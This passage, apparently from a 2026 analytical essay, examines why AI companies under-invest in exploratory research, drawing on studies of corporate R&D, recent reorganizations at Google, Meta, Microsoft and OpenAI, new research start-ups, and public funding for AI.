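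Competition can push organizations back toward exploration. Suppose labs that refine known methods all score about 50 on some measure of quality, with luck deciding which is slightly ahead. A lab that gambles on a new method scores 70 a quarter of the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 47.5. If only first place counts, gambling is a bad idea against one rival that plays safe, because playing safe would win half the time. Against nine such rivals, gambling still wins a quarter of the time, while playing safe wins only a tenth.

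March's own model gave the same general result, that variability becomes more useful as the number of competitors grows. How far this applies to AI depends on how much first place is worth. OpenAI and Anthropic both have billions of dollars in revenue, so a lab can do good business without being the best at everything, which weakens the case for risky research. The case is stronger for a lab that has fallen behind, since refining its existing methods may never bring it to the front.

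### Science in large American companies

Before the AI boom, companies seem to have been under strong pressure to do less research. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific articles by company employees to 4,068 listed American companies. They found that these companies took less part in scientific research between 1980 and 2006, while large companies patented more. Some of the decline came from newer companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programs also cut back markedly, most clearly in high-quality articles.

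Government statistics cited in the study show a similar trend. Basic and applied research together fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

Arora and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doing research in-house had become less profitable for companies, even though science remained as useful as ever for invention. They found no sign that inventions had become less dependent on science or used older science. Investors and acquirers also came to place less value on a company's scientific work, while the value they placed on patents held up. The study can't rule out that companies still did the research but stopped publishing it. However, research's share also fell in the government figures, which measure spending rather than publications.

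One possible reason for the decline is that universities and start-ups had become better sources of inventions, so a large company could buy what it once had to discover. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to globalization and to companies working in fewer lines of business. Narrower companies might do less research because, as Nelson argued in a 1959 article, basic research leads in unpredictable directions, and a company with many products is more likely to have a use for the results.

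Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied copying more directly, using about 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015. They counted citations to a company's scientific articles as internal use if they came from its own patents and as spillovers if they came from rivals' patents. Companies published more research when they used it themselves and less when their rivals used it. The stock market also valued research more when the company used it and less when rivals did. Over time, citations from rivals' patents grew faster than citations from the companies' own patents.

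Apple and Microsoft benefited from the work on graphical interfaces at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. But the lab also developed the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business and helped the company recover what it had spent on the lab.

Spillovers can also hurt the company more than the simple example suggests, because rivals may use its discovery to take its existing sales. Suppose the company captures half of the $3 billion but loses $600 million in sales of its older products. Its gain from success falls to $900 million. With a one in ten chance of success, the project is worth an expected $90 million, so the company turns it down after all.

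Arora, Belenzon and Sheer don't claim that spillovers caused companies to do less research. They also studied only manufacturers, whose patents and articles may be a poor guide to software companies that keep important methods secret. Still, their results fit the underinvestment argument, and they are harder to explain if companies do research mainly to absorb other people's ideas.

### After a stock market listing

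Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, so it matters whether listing changes the kind of research a company does. Comparing companies before and after they list can be misleading, because many may list just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that had all filed to go public, some of which later withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls shortly after they file, so he compared companies that filed in the same year but faced different market conditions over the next two months. A brief dip in the NASDAQ index should have little effect on a company's inventions years later, except by causing it to stay private. As a check, he tested NASDAQ movements outside that two-month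 window and found that they had no effect on later innovation.

Going public reduced the novelty of companies' patents by about 40% over the next five years, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change. Important inventors became more likely to leave, and the ones who stayed produced less novel work. The companies offset some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. Acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in those five years, and were of higher quality than the ones they produced themselves.

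In the version that Jonathan Dworin describes, the sample included more than 2,000 technology firms and roughly 45,000 patents. But almost a third of the withdrawn listings from 1985 to 2003 came in 2000, as the dot-com bubble collapsed (Stanford GSB, 2013), so the results may partly reflect what was unusual about that year's companies.

The 40% drop is a poor forecast for Anthropic or OpenAI. Both have already raised enormous sums from investors who watch their revenue closely, so a listing may change less for them than it did for a typical technology firm in the 1990s. Bernstein's explanations could still apply. He found some evidence that managers of listed companies choose more conventional projects to protect their careers. He also considered a more benign possibility, that companies with new access to capital concentrate on selling what they have already invented. In that case, a listed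 lab might do less exploratory research and buy start-ups that have done it.

### How quickly rivals catch up in AI

A frontier lab doesn't have much time to profit from a lead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) found that the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Competitors with data centers can presumably catch up faster.

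A follower could save a lot of money. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so a rival that knew the final training method could in principle have skipped most of the rest. No real rival knows that much, and it is still unclear whether followers spend less on experiments. But Denain and Wu list several ways followers can learn, including publications, rumors and studying how a released model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower, who can then concentrate on achieving it, and a company can't keep that knowledge secret once it releases the product.

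Distillation is more direct. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to imitate the answers. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, had extracted fewer. They also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give this little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the internet.

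Through distillation, a company with chips and competent engineers can acquire abilities from a stronger model without knowing how that model was made. This is close to the case in which Cohen and Levinthal's argument fails, where a company can use outside knowledge without doing the research itself. Distillation also shortens the leader's head start, which was the main source of profit from a discovery in the earlier table.

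Some discoveries are harder to copy through distillation. A follower may learn from a model's answers what good reasoning looks like, but it learns little about how to train or run the model more cheaply. Labs therefore have a reason to prefer research that lowers their own costs over research that gives a model new abilities, though customers' demand for those abilities is a reason to do the opposite. A follower also can't count on distillation to surpass the model it copies, so it needs its own ideas if it wants to lead. Epoch AI, for example, credits DeepSeek's new techniques with letting it train its v3 model on about a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3, the next best open model at the time.

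Fast imitation reduces the leader's profit from each discovery but also makes it riskier for the leader to stop improving its models. Epoch AI expects companies to struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability, which puts pressure on them to keep improving their models or to offer better services around them. This can change the decision of the company in the original example that captures only 20% of the $3 billion, or $600 million. If a rival would otherwise make the same discovery and take $500 million of the company's existing sales, success is worth $1.1 billion to the company. Its expected return rises to $110 million, so it funds the project it previously declined.

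But the company has this defensive reason only if it thinks a rival is likely to get there first. That is plausible for a better coding model, which every lab is trying to build, but much less so for an odd idea that no other lab is pursuing, which the company would lose nothing by leaving alone. Labs can also respond to competition with larger training runs and refinements of known methods, which bring returns before rivals catch up. Fast catch-up therefore probably leads labs to spend more on model development overall, but a smaller share of it on speculative work that takes years to bring returns.

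## What has happened to exploratory research groups inside AI companies?

Outsiders can often see when a lab merges, shrinks or closes an exploratory research group, though company accounts don't show how much of this research the lab does. Since 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all concentrated people and chips on their main language models. Exploratory groups clearly lost out at Meta and Microsoft. The evidence from Google and OpenAI is harder to interpret, partly because many of the well-known people who left had been running products.

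### Google

Until 2023 Google had two large AI research groups with separate leaders. Google Brain was part of the Google Research division, and its staff had helped invent the transformer. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was best known for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two groups into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, became chief scientist. His first project was the series of large models that became Gemini.

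Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, justified the change to employees by saying that one focused team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams that built large models would move from Google Research to DeepMind, to concentrate compute-intensive work in one place. Google Research kept a mandate for foundational work on machine learning and algorithms, alongside quantum computing and applied science. Google therefore kept exploratory research but separated much of it from the teams with the most chips.

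DeepMind meanwhile took on more responsibility for products. The Gemini app team joined it in October 2024, and Pichai's *The AI opportunity* (2024) again gave the pace of progress as a reason for reorganizing. In June 2025 Google put DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge of AI-powered product development across the company (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025).

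Google also became more careful about publishing. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Dean had told staff the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field. In the invented example in the previous section, a six-month lead was just enough to make a project worth funding.

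Several of Google's best-known researchers left in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, a coauthor of the transformer paper and co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the two departures came within two days of each other and that Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from his own start-up.

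On August 5, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind. Hassabis explained that he felt artificial general intelligence was close and wanted time "to focus on the big picture" (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Dean left the same day to found Discovery Loop with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

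虎嗅网 saw the changes as the end of DeepMind's independence, with a lab shaped by its founder's scientific ideals becoming a standard corporate R&D department. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the changes meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. A Google spokesperson said the moves by Hassabis and Dean were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

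Peers is probably closer to the truth about August. Most of the shift toward products had happened by then, in reorganizations that began in 2023. Kavukcuoglu is himself a researcher who started DeepMind's deep learning team. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had all helped lead Gemini, so when they left, Google lost some of the people building its main product while the next version was months late. Their departures aren't good evidence that Google was closing exploratory groups.

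### Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its research lab FAIR in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. FAIR's researchers were largely free to choose their topics and published most of their results. The lab produced the first of Meta's Llama language models in early 2023, but a separate product group called GenAI took over the later ones.

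FAIR then became less of a priority inside the company. Its head, Joelle Pineau, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. That month, former employees told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the lab was dying slowly as attention and computing power went to GenAI. LeCun disagreed and called the change a new beginning, in which FAIR could return to long-term goals because another group was handling the products.

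Two months later, after a disappointing reception for Llama 4, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became part of the new organization. Wang told staff in August that FAIR would supply ideas for large training runs by TBD Lab, a small elite group. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organization, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Wang justified the cuts by saying that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

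LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, which put him at odds with the plan he was supposed to support. He also gave a commercial reason in his announcement, saying that the systems he wanted to build would have many uses outside Meta's business. This is Nelson's old argument about narrow companies.

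### Microsoft

The most detailed inside account comes from John Langford, a machine learning researcher who helped found Microsoft's AI Frontiers group in 2023. In his blog post *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), Langford recalls that he and several colleagues thought research at the company had become too scattered. One person with a clever idea couldn't work fast enough or build a strong enough baseline, the conventional system that a new method has to beat, so good ideas tended to arrive "late and unconvincing".

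AI Frontiers brought together about 50 people inside Microsoft Research. On its page from before the reorganization, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the group promised both the freedom to pursue ideas and "focused, collaborative execution", with open publication. Much of the group worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In New York, Langford and others worked on more basic methods, including a new training objective, a better training algorithm and a variant of the transformer.

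In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger organization that builds the company's own models. Langford understood why, since each side was ahead of the other in some areas. But he found that Microsoft AI's leaders, who had come from the start-up Inflection, believed in "scaling, and aggressively not research". When scaling is the whole plan, most of the effort goes into obtaining and refining data. Langford writes that he couldn't get new methods used or even seriously considered, so he found places for his staff as best he could and left. By his account, the group's other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

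Microsoft's account differs. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the group's page, updated on September 14, described the lab as joining Microsoft AI and continuing its research on agents and models there. Both accounts could be true, since the agent work is closer to products and may well have continued while the basic methods work in New York lost its support.

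Microsoft's leaders hadn't given up on research either. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, from March 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella wanted models with "real product impact", including lower running costs, as well as "the next set of research breakthroughs". *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that in August Ali Farhadi, the head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, with the company building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. A company trying to catch up has an obvious reason to start with methods that already work elsewhere.

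Langford thinks this is shortsighted, and gives the transformer variant as an example. Experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggest to him that a version of it might match an ordinary model twice its size, which would save a great deal in training and serving. The published results that EconoTimes describes are more modest, with one-billion-parameter models matching or nearly matching standard transformers trained on about 50% more text. Those models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and many methods that help small models stop helping at larger sizes, so the value of this one depends on a bigger and more expensive test. Langford's group needed chips for that test, and chips had been a severe bottleneck even before the move.

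### OpenAI

At OpenAI, which still describes research as its purpose, the dispute has been over resources. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had worked on the company's reasoning models, left in January 2026 after almost seven years, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. The following month, the Financial Times reported that several senior people had left as OpenAI prioritized ChatGPT over longer-term work. According to its sources, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those working on anything other than language models often got too few or none.

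The chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this. He said that long-term, foundational research still used most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that the company had hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His claim is hard to reconcile with the spending figures unless he defines foundational research very broadly. In the 2025 estimates, all model development used only 50% to 64% of OpenAI's compute. Exploratory work could have used most of the compute only if it made up nearly all model development, or if the split had changed a lot by early 2026.

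The sources' account has weaknesses too. A researcher who is denied chips will naturally think the company is turning away from research, when executives may have just thought another research project was better. The Financial Times described such a disagreement between Tworek and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who considered the existing approach to language models more promising.

OpenAI cut back further that spring. At least 11 senior executives and project leaders left between April and mid-July, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. They included the leaders of the Sora video project, OpenAI Labs and OpenAI for Science. The article reports that OpenAI had downgraded or closed "side tasks" such as video generation, hardware and AI for science to concentrate on revenue and business customers.

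This is good evidence that OpenAI narrowed its range, but weaker evidence about fundamental research, because video generators and hardware are products and the 11 also included people who ran data center projects. Fidji Simo, the executive who led much of the cutback, left for health reasons.

### How a group loses its chips

Suppose a research manager has 10,000 chips, and a new flagship model needs all of them for ten weeks. A researcher asks to borrow a tenth of them for the whole run to test an unusual idea. Training on the other 9,000 would take about 11.1 weeks, a delay of roughly eight days. Sales staff can estimate the cost of that delay, but nobody knows what the idea is worth. If the flagship is already late, even a manager who likes research will usually say no.

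Since August 2026, one executive at Google has overseen Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. This makes it easier to move a good idea into a product, but also to take chips from an experiment when the product is behind schedule. Before the merger, two groups with separate leaders could reach different conclusions about the same idea. They also duplicated each other's work, which is a serious problem when chips are scarce. Langford counted at least four separate efforts within Microsoft to build the software for training models.

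A researcher who is refused chips can test an idea only on small models and against weak baselines. The results look unconvincing, so the first refusal can appear justified and the next request fails too. Langford started AI Frontiers partly to escape this cycle by pooling people. By his account this worked for a while, but it left the group dependent on a company that could move it without its consent.

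Publication rules affect what researchers choose to work on. When they can publish, scientists elsewhere can judge their work, and a good paper can help its author get promoted or find another job even if no product uses it. When a company delays or blocks papers, its own managers become the main judges. Managers can easily see that someone improved the flagship model's test scores, but it is much harder for them to judge a theory that may matter in five years. An ambitious researcher may therefore switch to working on the flagship model without being told to.

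Groups with a route to a product also have allies. If the coding team needs a more stable training algorithm, its managers will argue for the people trying to invent one. No other team is waiting for an exploratory group's results, so the group relies on a senior patron such as LeCun or Dean. That protection ends when the patron leaves or loses influence. Langford writes that people at Microsoft Research could once expect good things to follow from good work, but that he no longer trusted this basic deal.

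### Did the work stop or move?

Much of the exploratory research may simply have moved. Google Research still has a mandate for foundational work, and Hassabis continues to advise DeepMind on research. Shazeer and Jumper went to other frontier labs, as did Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic. All three remain in the field, which may have gained if they got more chips or better colleagues.

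When researchers leave a company, their exploratory work may continue or end, depending on what they do next. LeCun took his research program with him when he left Meta, so most of what Meta lost continued elsewhere. A researcher who leaves a project on unusual architectures to tune another company's language model is still doing AI research, but the original project may have ended. Language models could then improve as fast as before, or faster, while researchers explore fewer approaches.

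Looking at the famous researchers who left also makes the outcomes seem better than they were. LeCun and Dean could each raise about a billion dollars, but few of the people who lost their jobs at Meta in October 2025 could do the same. Nobody has published a count of where those people went or what they work on now. Lists of departures also leave out some losses. Langford apologized in his post that AI Frontiers would have no internships in the coming year, which means fewer students learning to do this kind of work.

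### New companies with patient money

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It is developing world models, systems that learn, partly from video and other sensor data, to predict how their surroundings will change. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research, would not have a product in three months or revenue in six, and could take years to reach commercial uses.

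Discovery Loop aims to automate research, from proposing questions to running experiments and evaluating the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that the founders came up with the idea only weeks before announcing it and had no staff or office at launch. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion by December 2. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, including LeCun, also invested.

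Discovery Loop had 43 people by then, slightly fewer than AI Frontiers, but about $28 million in capital per person. Dean writes that the company had already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also says its productivity per person is at least ten times what the team has seen elsewhere, but doesn't say how he measured it.

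Google's investment in Discovery Loop makes it harder to say whether the research has left the company. Google is also supplying Discovery Loop's cloud computing, including the compute for its first year, according to 虎嗅网, and the two companies plan to work together on machine learning software. If Discovery Loop finds something valuable, Alphabet will benefit as a part owner, and if Discovery Loop fails, other investors will share the loss. This partly addresses the underinvestment problem, although a small stake may return much less than owning the discovery outright.

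Neither company has said how long its investors agreed to wait. Venture capital funds typically last about ten years, which sets an outer limit for many investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean expects a "lengthy" journey and has suggested that a good long-term research problem takes around five years. He thinks a two-year problem may be too obvious to lead to a breakthrough, and a twenty-year problem is probably too ambitious without a clear plan.

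The money raised so far could fund Discovery Loop and AMI Labs for five years, but only with modest computing. Discovery Loop could spend $240 million a year and AMI Labs about $206 million. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025, by the estimate in an earlier section, so each company's entire annual budget would be at most 3% of that. At OpenAI's rate, Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last less than eight weeks. Both companies can therefore afford many small and medium-sized experiments, but they will probably need new investors or a large partner to test a successful one at full scale.

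New investors will want evidence, and a company may have to look for customers earlier than its founders would like. HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation and has said little about what it will sell. But four months after its launch, it is already sharing early results with a few other businesses.

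Researchers who leave large labs to found startups can also return before the startup runs out of money. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in 2025 and within months released its first product, a service for customizing models. In January 2026, two cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI.

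## Can universities and governments supply what companies do not?

Universities and governments don't need to sell a product next year, so they are the obvious places to continue research that companies drop. They still write most AI papers and train most of the field's researchers. But they have far less compute than the frontier labs, so they can take over some kinds of fundamental research much more easily than others.

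### How much of the field has moved to industry

The best-known account of the shift is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that companies had pulled ahead in talent, compute and large models. About 70% of new AI PhDs were going straight into industry, as *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) recounts, and companies had built all ten of the largest models. Two of the three researchers had already written in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) about a "compute divide" separating large companies and elite universities from smaller institutions.

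Other counts from those years agree. Teams made up only of company researchers trained about 81% of large-scale models in 2022, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Early that year, the largest language models that anyone could download for free had between 6 and 20 billion weights. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes them as 10 to 100 times smaller than the ones companies had developed.

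According to the newest figures, from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and universities produced one. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, looking for models that set records, matter historically or attract many citations. A small model that a university group builds to test an idea would rarely qualify.

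The pattern is nearly the opposite for papers. Universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024 and companies wrote 11.5%, though in the United States the companies' share was about a quarter. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but 6 of the top 100 of 2024. These counts seem to leave out papers written jointly with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. One likely reason for the drop is secrecy, since companies may be doing as much influential research as before but publishing less of it.

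More new AI PhDs are also taking academic jobs. In the United States and Canada, the number rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while the number who took jobs in industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. Industry's share therefore fell from 77% to 65%. The survey doesn't cover professors who leave for companies, or whether the most promising graduates still choose industry. But universities can clearly recruit young AI researchers when they have positions to offer.

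### University research that companies pay for

Companies also influence research outside their own labs by funding it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. Company-funded papers made up 0.6% of the total in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% by 2022. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022.

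The company figures are probably too low. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and a company's own employees may not have a grant to acknowledge. The sample also lacks NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, because the database didn't cover it.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. The second comparison is misleading because the percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which favors small groups.

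A group has an h-index of 50 if 50 of its papers have at least 50 citations each. If every paper had exactly 50 citations, a group of 100 papers would have an h-index of 50 and score 50%, while a group of 1,000 papers would have the same h-index but score only 5%. Company-funded papers were by far the smallest of the three groups.

The medians don't have this problem, but they can't show that company money makes research better, because companies may choose well-known researchers who work on popular topics. The correlation between type of funding and citations was 0.133, so type of funding accounted for less than 2% of the variation in citations.

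The study's full title also mentions "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias", but both effects are small. Papers with company funding cited each other about two percentage points more than papers in general cited them, and the equivalent gap was larger for the other two groups. The works that company-funded papers cited were 4.79 years old on average, at most three months newer than those cited by the other groups (4.92 and 5.03 years).

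### Does industry narrow what researchers study?

A more serious worry is that companies affect which ideas anyone works on. A field that has invested in the tools and skills for one technology can get stuck with it, even if another would have been better. The underinvestment problem applies here too, since a lab that keeps working on an alternative would share the benefits with everyone else.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in AI papers that researchers had posted to a large public archive by August 2020. An algorithm sorted the papers' abstracts into more than 500 topics, based on which words tended to appear together. Klinger and colleagues then measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two:

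diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of one topic × share of the other × distance between them)

If two completely different topics, at a distance of 1, each have half the papers, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one grows to 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.09, even though both topics still exist.

The field's diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stalled from about 2017, on the measures that account for the size of each topic. Only some of the checks, such as those using a different sorting algorithm, showed the field getting narrower.

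Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without company authors. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers of each kind, so that the larger group wouldn't look more diverse because of its size. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated more on language, computer vision, advertising, recommendation systems and hardware. Researchers elsewhere worked more on medical imaging, health care, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning, the family of techniques behind current models.

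The difference is much less clear between individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them over 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies' research was usually narrower, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5 of the 18 versions of the calculation. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organizations, along with Google and Microsoft, though these rankings are very uncertain. Professors at leading universities also seem drawn to fashionable methods.

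Later studies found university and company research even harder to tell apart. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large conferences between 2010 and 2023. The 1,919 papers with both university and company authors did not differ much in content from the others. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. It found that academic and company research grew more alike, especially after a major change in technology, and that academia became a less dominant source of knowledge.

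This evidence is compatible with the field becoming less varied, since universities that follow companies into the same topics would also make the two groups look more similar. To check whether this is happening, someone would have to repeat the measurement of total diversity for the years since 2020, which include the boom that followed ChatGPT.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and the ARC tests of machine reasoning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward artificial general intelligence by five to ten years. He said this was because frontier labs had stopped publishing their research and language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that nearly everyone was working on the same thing.

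One reply is that industry's success brought far more people and money into the whole field. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. A topic whose share fell from 5% to 3% over that time would still have grown from about 5,100 papers a year to 7,700. In 2024 researchers still published about 17,500 papers on evolutionary computation, which improves programs by a process like natural selection, and 11,500 on logic and reasoning.

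Chollet had anticipated this, saying that far fewer people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016 but that progress had felt faster because they were exploring more directions. Counting papers can't refute that, since one well-equipped group may matter more than a thousand papers from people without chips. But his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay looks too high. Language models have improved enormously since he gave it, and some neglected approach would have had to improve even more. His complaint is more convincing as a description of where attention and chips went.

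### What governments spend

The US government awarded $5.05 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, plus about $0.8 billion in contracts and similar agreements, according to Stanford HAI. Health agencies provided about 42% of the grant money, much of it presumably for using AI in medicine rather than improving AI itself. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of basic science, provided about 38%, or $1.9 billion.

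American public funding then became much less predictable. The NSF canceled more than a thousand grants in 2025, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, while largely sparing AI. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026, slightly less than the year before.

Cuts to other sciences could affect AI even if AI's own funding is spared. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* that current AI rests on decades of basic research in other fields, and that mathematicians and physicists can help explain why AI systems behave as they do. They compare this to the steam engine, which engineers could fully exploit only after scientists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. The paper came out of an NSF-funded workshop, and its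 contributors would benefit from the funding they recommend. Still, the White House also called for investment in the science of AI, including interpretability and robustness, in its own AI plan of July 2025.

Other governments have announced increases. In October 2025 the European Commission said it aimed to double spending on AI in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, to more than €3 billion a year. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years from 2026. China's central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) for science and technology across all fields in 2025, 10% more than the year before. Chinese state funds have also invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies since 2000 (Quartz, 2026), but only some of that money pays for research.

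These amounts are hard to compare with one another, and even harder to compare with company spending:

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US AI grants, 2024 | $5.05 billion | Research in all fields that involves AI, including medicine |
| NSF part of those grants | about $1.9 billion | Mostly university research |
| EU target for Horizon Europe | more than €3 billion a year | AI research and its uses in science and industry |
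| UK Research and Innovation, from 2026 | £1.6 billion over four years | AI research, skills and infrastructure |
| China's central science budget, 2025 | about $55 billion | All science and technology |
| OpenAI research compute, 2025 | about $8.3 billion | Chips for all model development |

Governments could easily be paying for more fundamental AI research than OpenAI does, even though OpenAI spent more on research compute in 2025 than the US government gave out in AI grants the year before. Only an unknown part of that compute went to fundamental research. The compute figure also leaves out salaries, while grants go largely to salaries and students.

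Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* shows an even larger gap, comparing $20.4 billion of American public spending from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The private money was invested in companies, which can spend it on data centers, advertising or anything else.

### Chips for researchers to share

Governments also provide computing directly. Since 2024, the NSF in the United States has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on computers owned by public agencies and private companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany that opened the same year, has about 24,000.

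OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took roughly 63,000 chips and 122 days to train, based on the middle of Epoch AI's estimates. If the chips in the public machines do about as much work as OpenAI's, the same run would take about 320 days on all of JUPITER and nearly four years on all of Isambard-AI. During that time, no other researchers, including climate scientists and biologists, could use the machine.

By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips, more than 70 times as many as JUPITER. To match a frontier lab, a government would have to spend several times its current AI research budget on a single project. It could do so, but it would then have to choose, as the companies do, between using the chips for one flagship model and using them for many experiments.

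### Is public research worth the money?

Economists have trouble measuring the returns to public research because governments tend to fund promising subjects. A field that gets more money and then produces more inventions might have produced them anyway. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat found a way to avoid this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

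Panels of scientists rank grant applications to the NIH, and each institute funds them in order until its money runs out. An area of research may get somewhat more money in one year than in another because several of its applications land just above the cutoff instead of just below it. Applications that close together are probably about equally good, so the difference in funding is partly luck. Azoulay and colleagues used these differences and found that an extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. About half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

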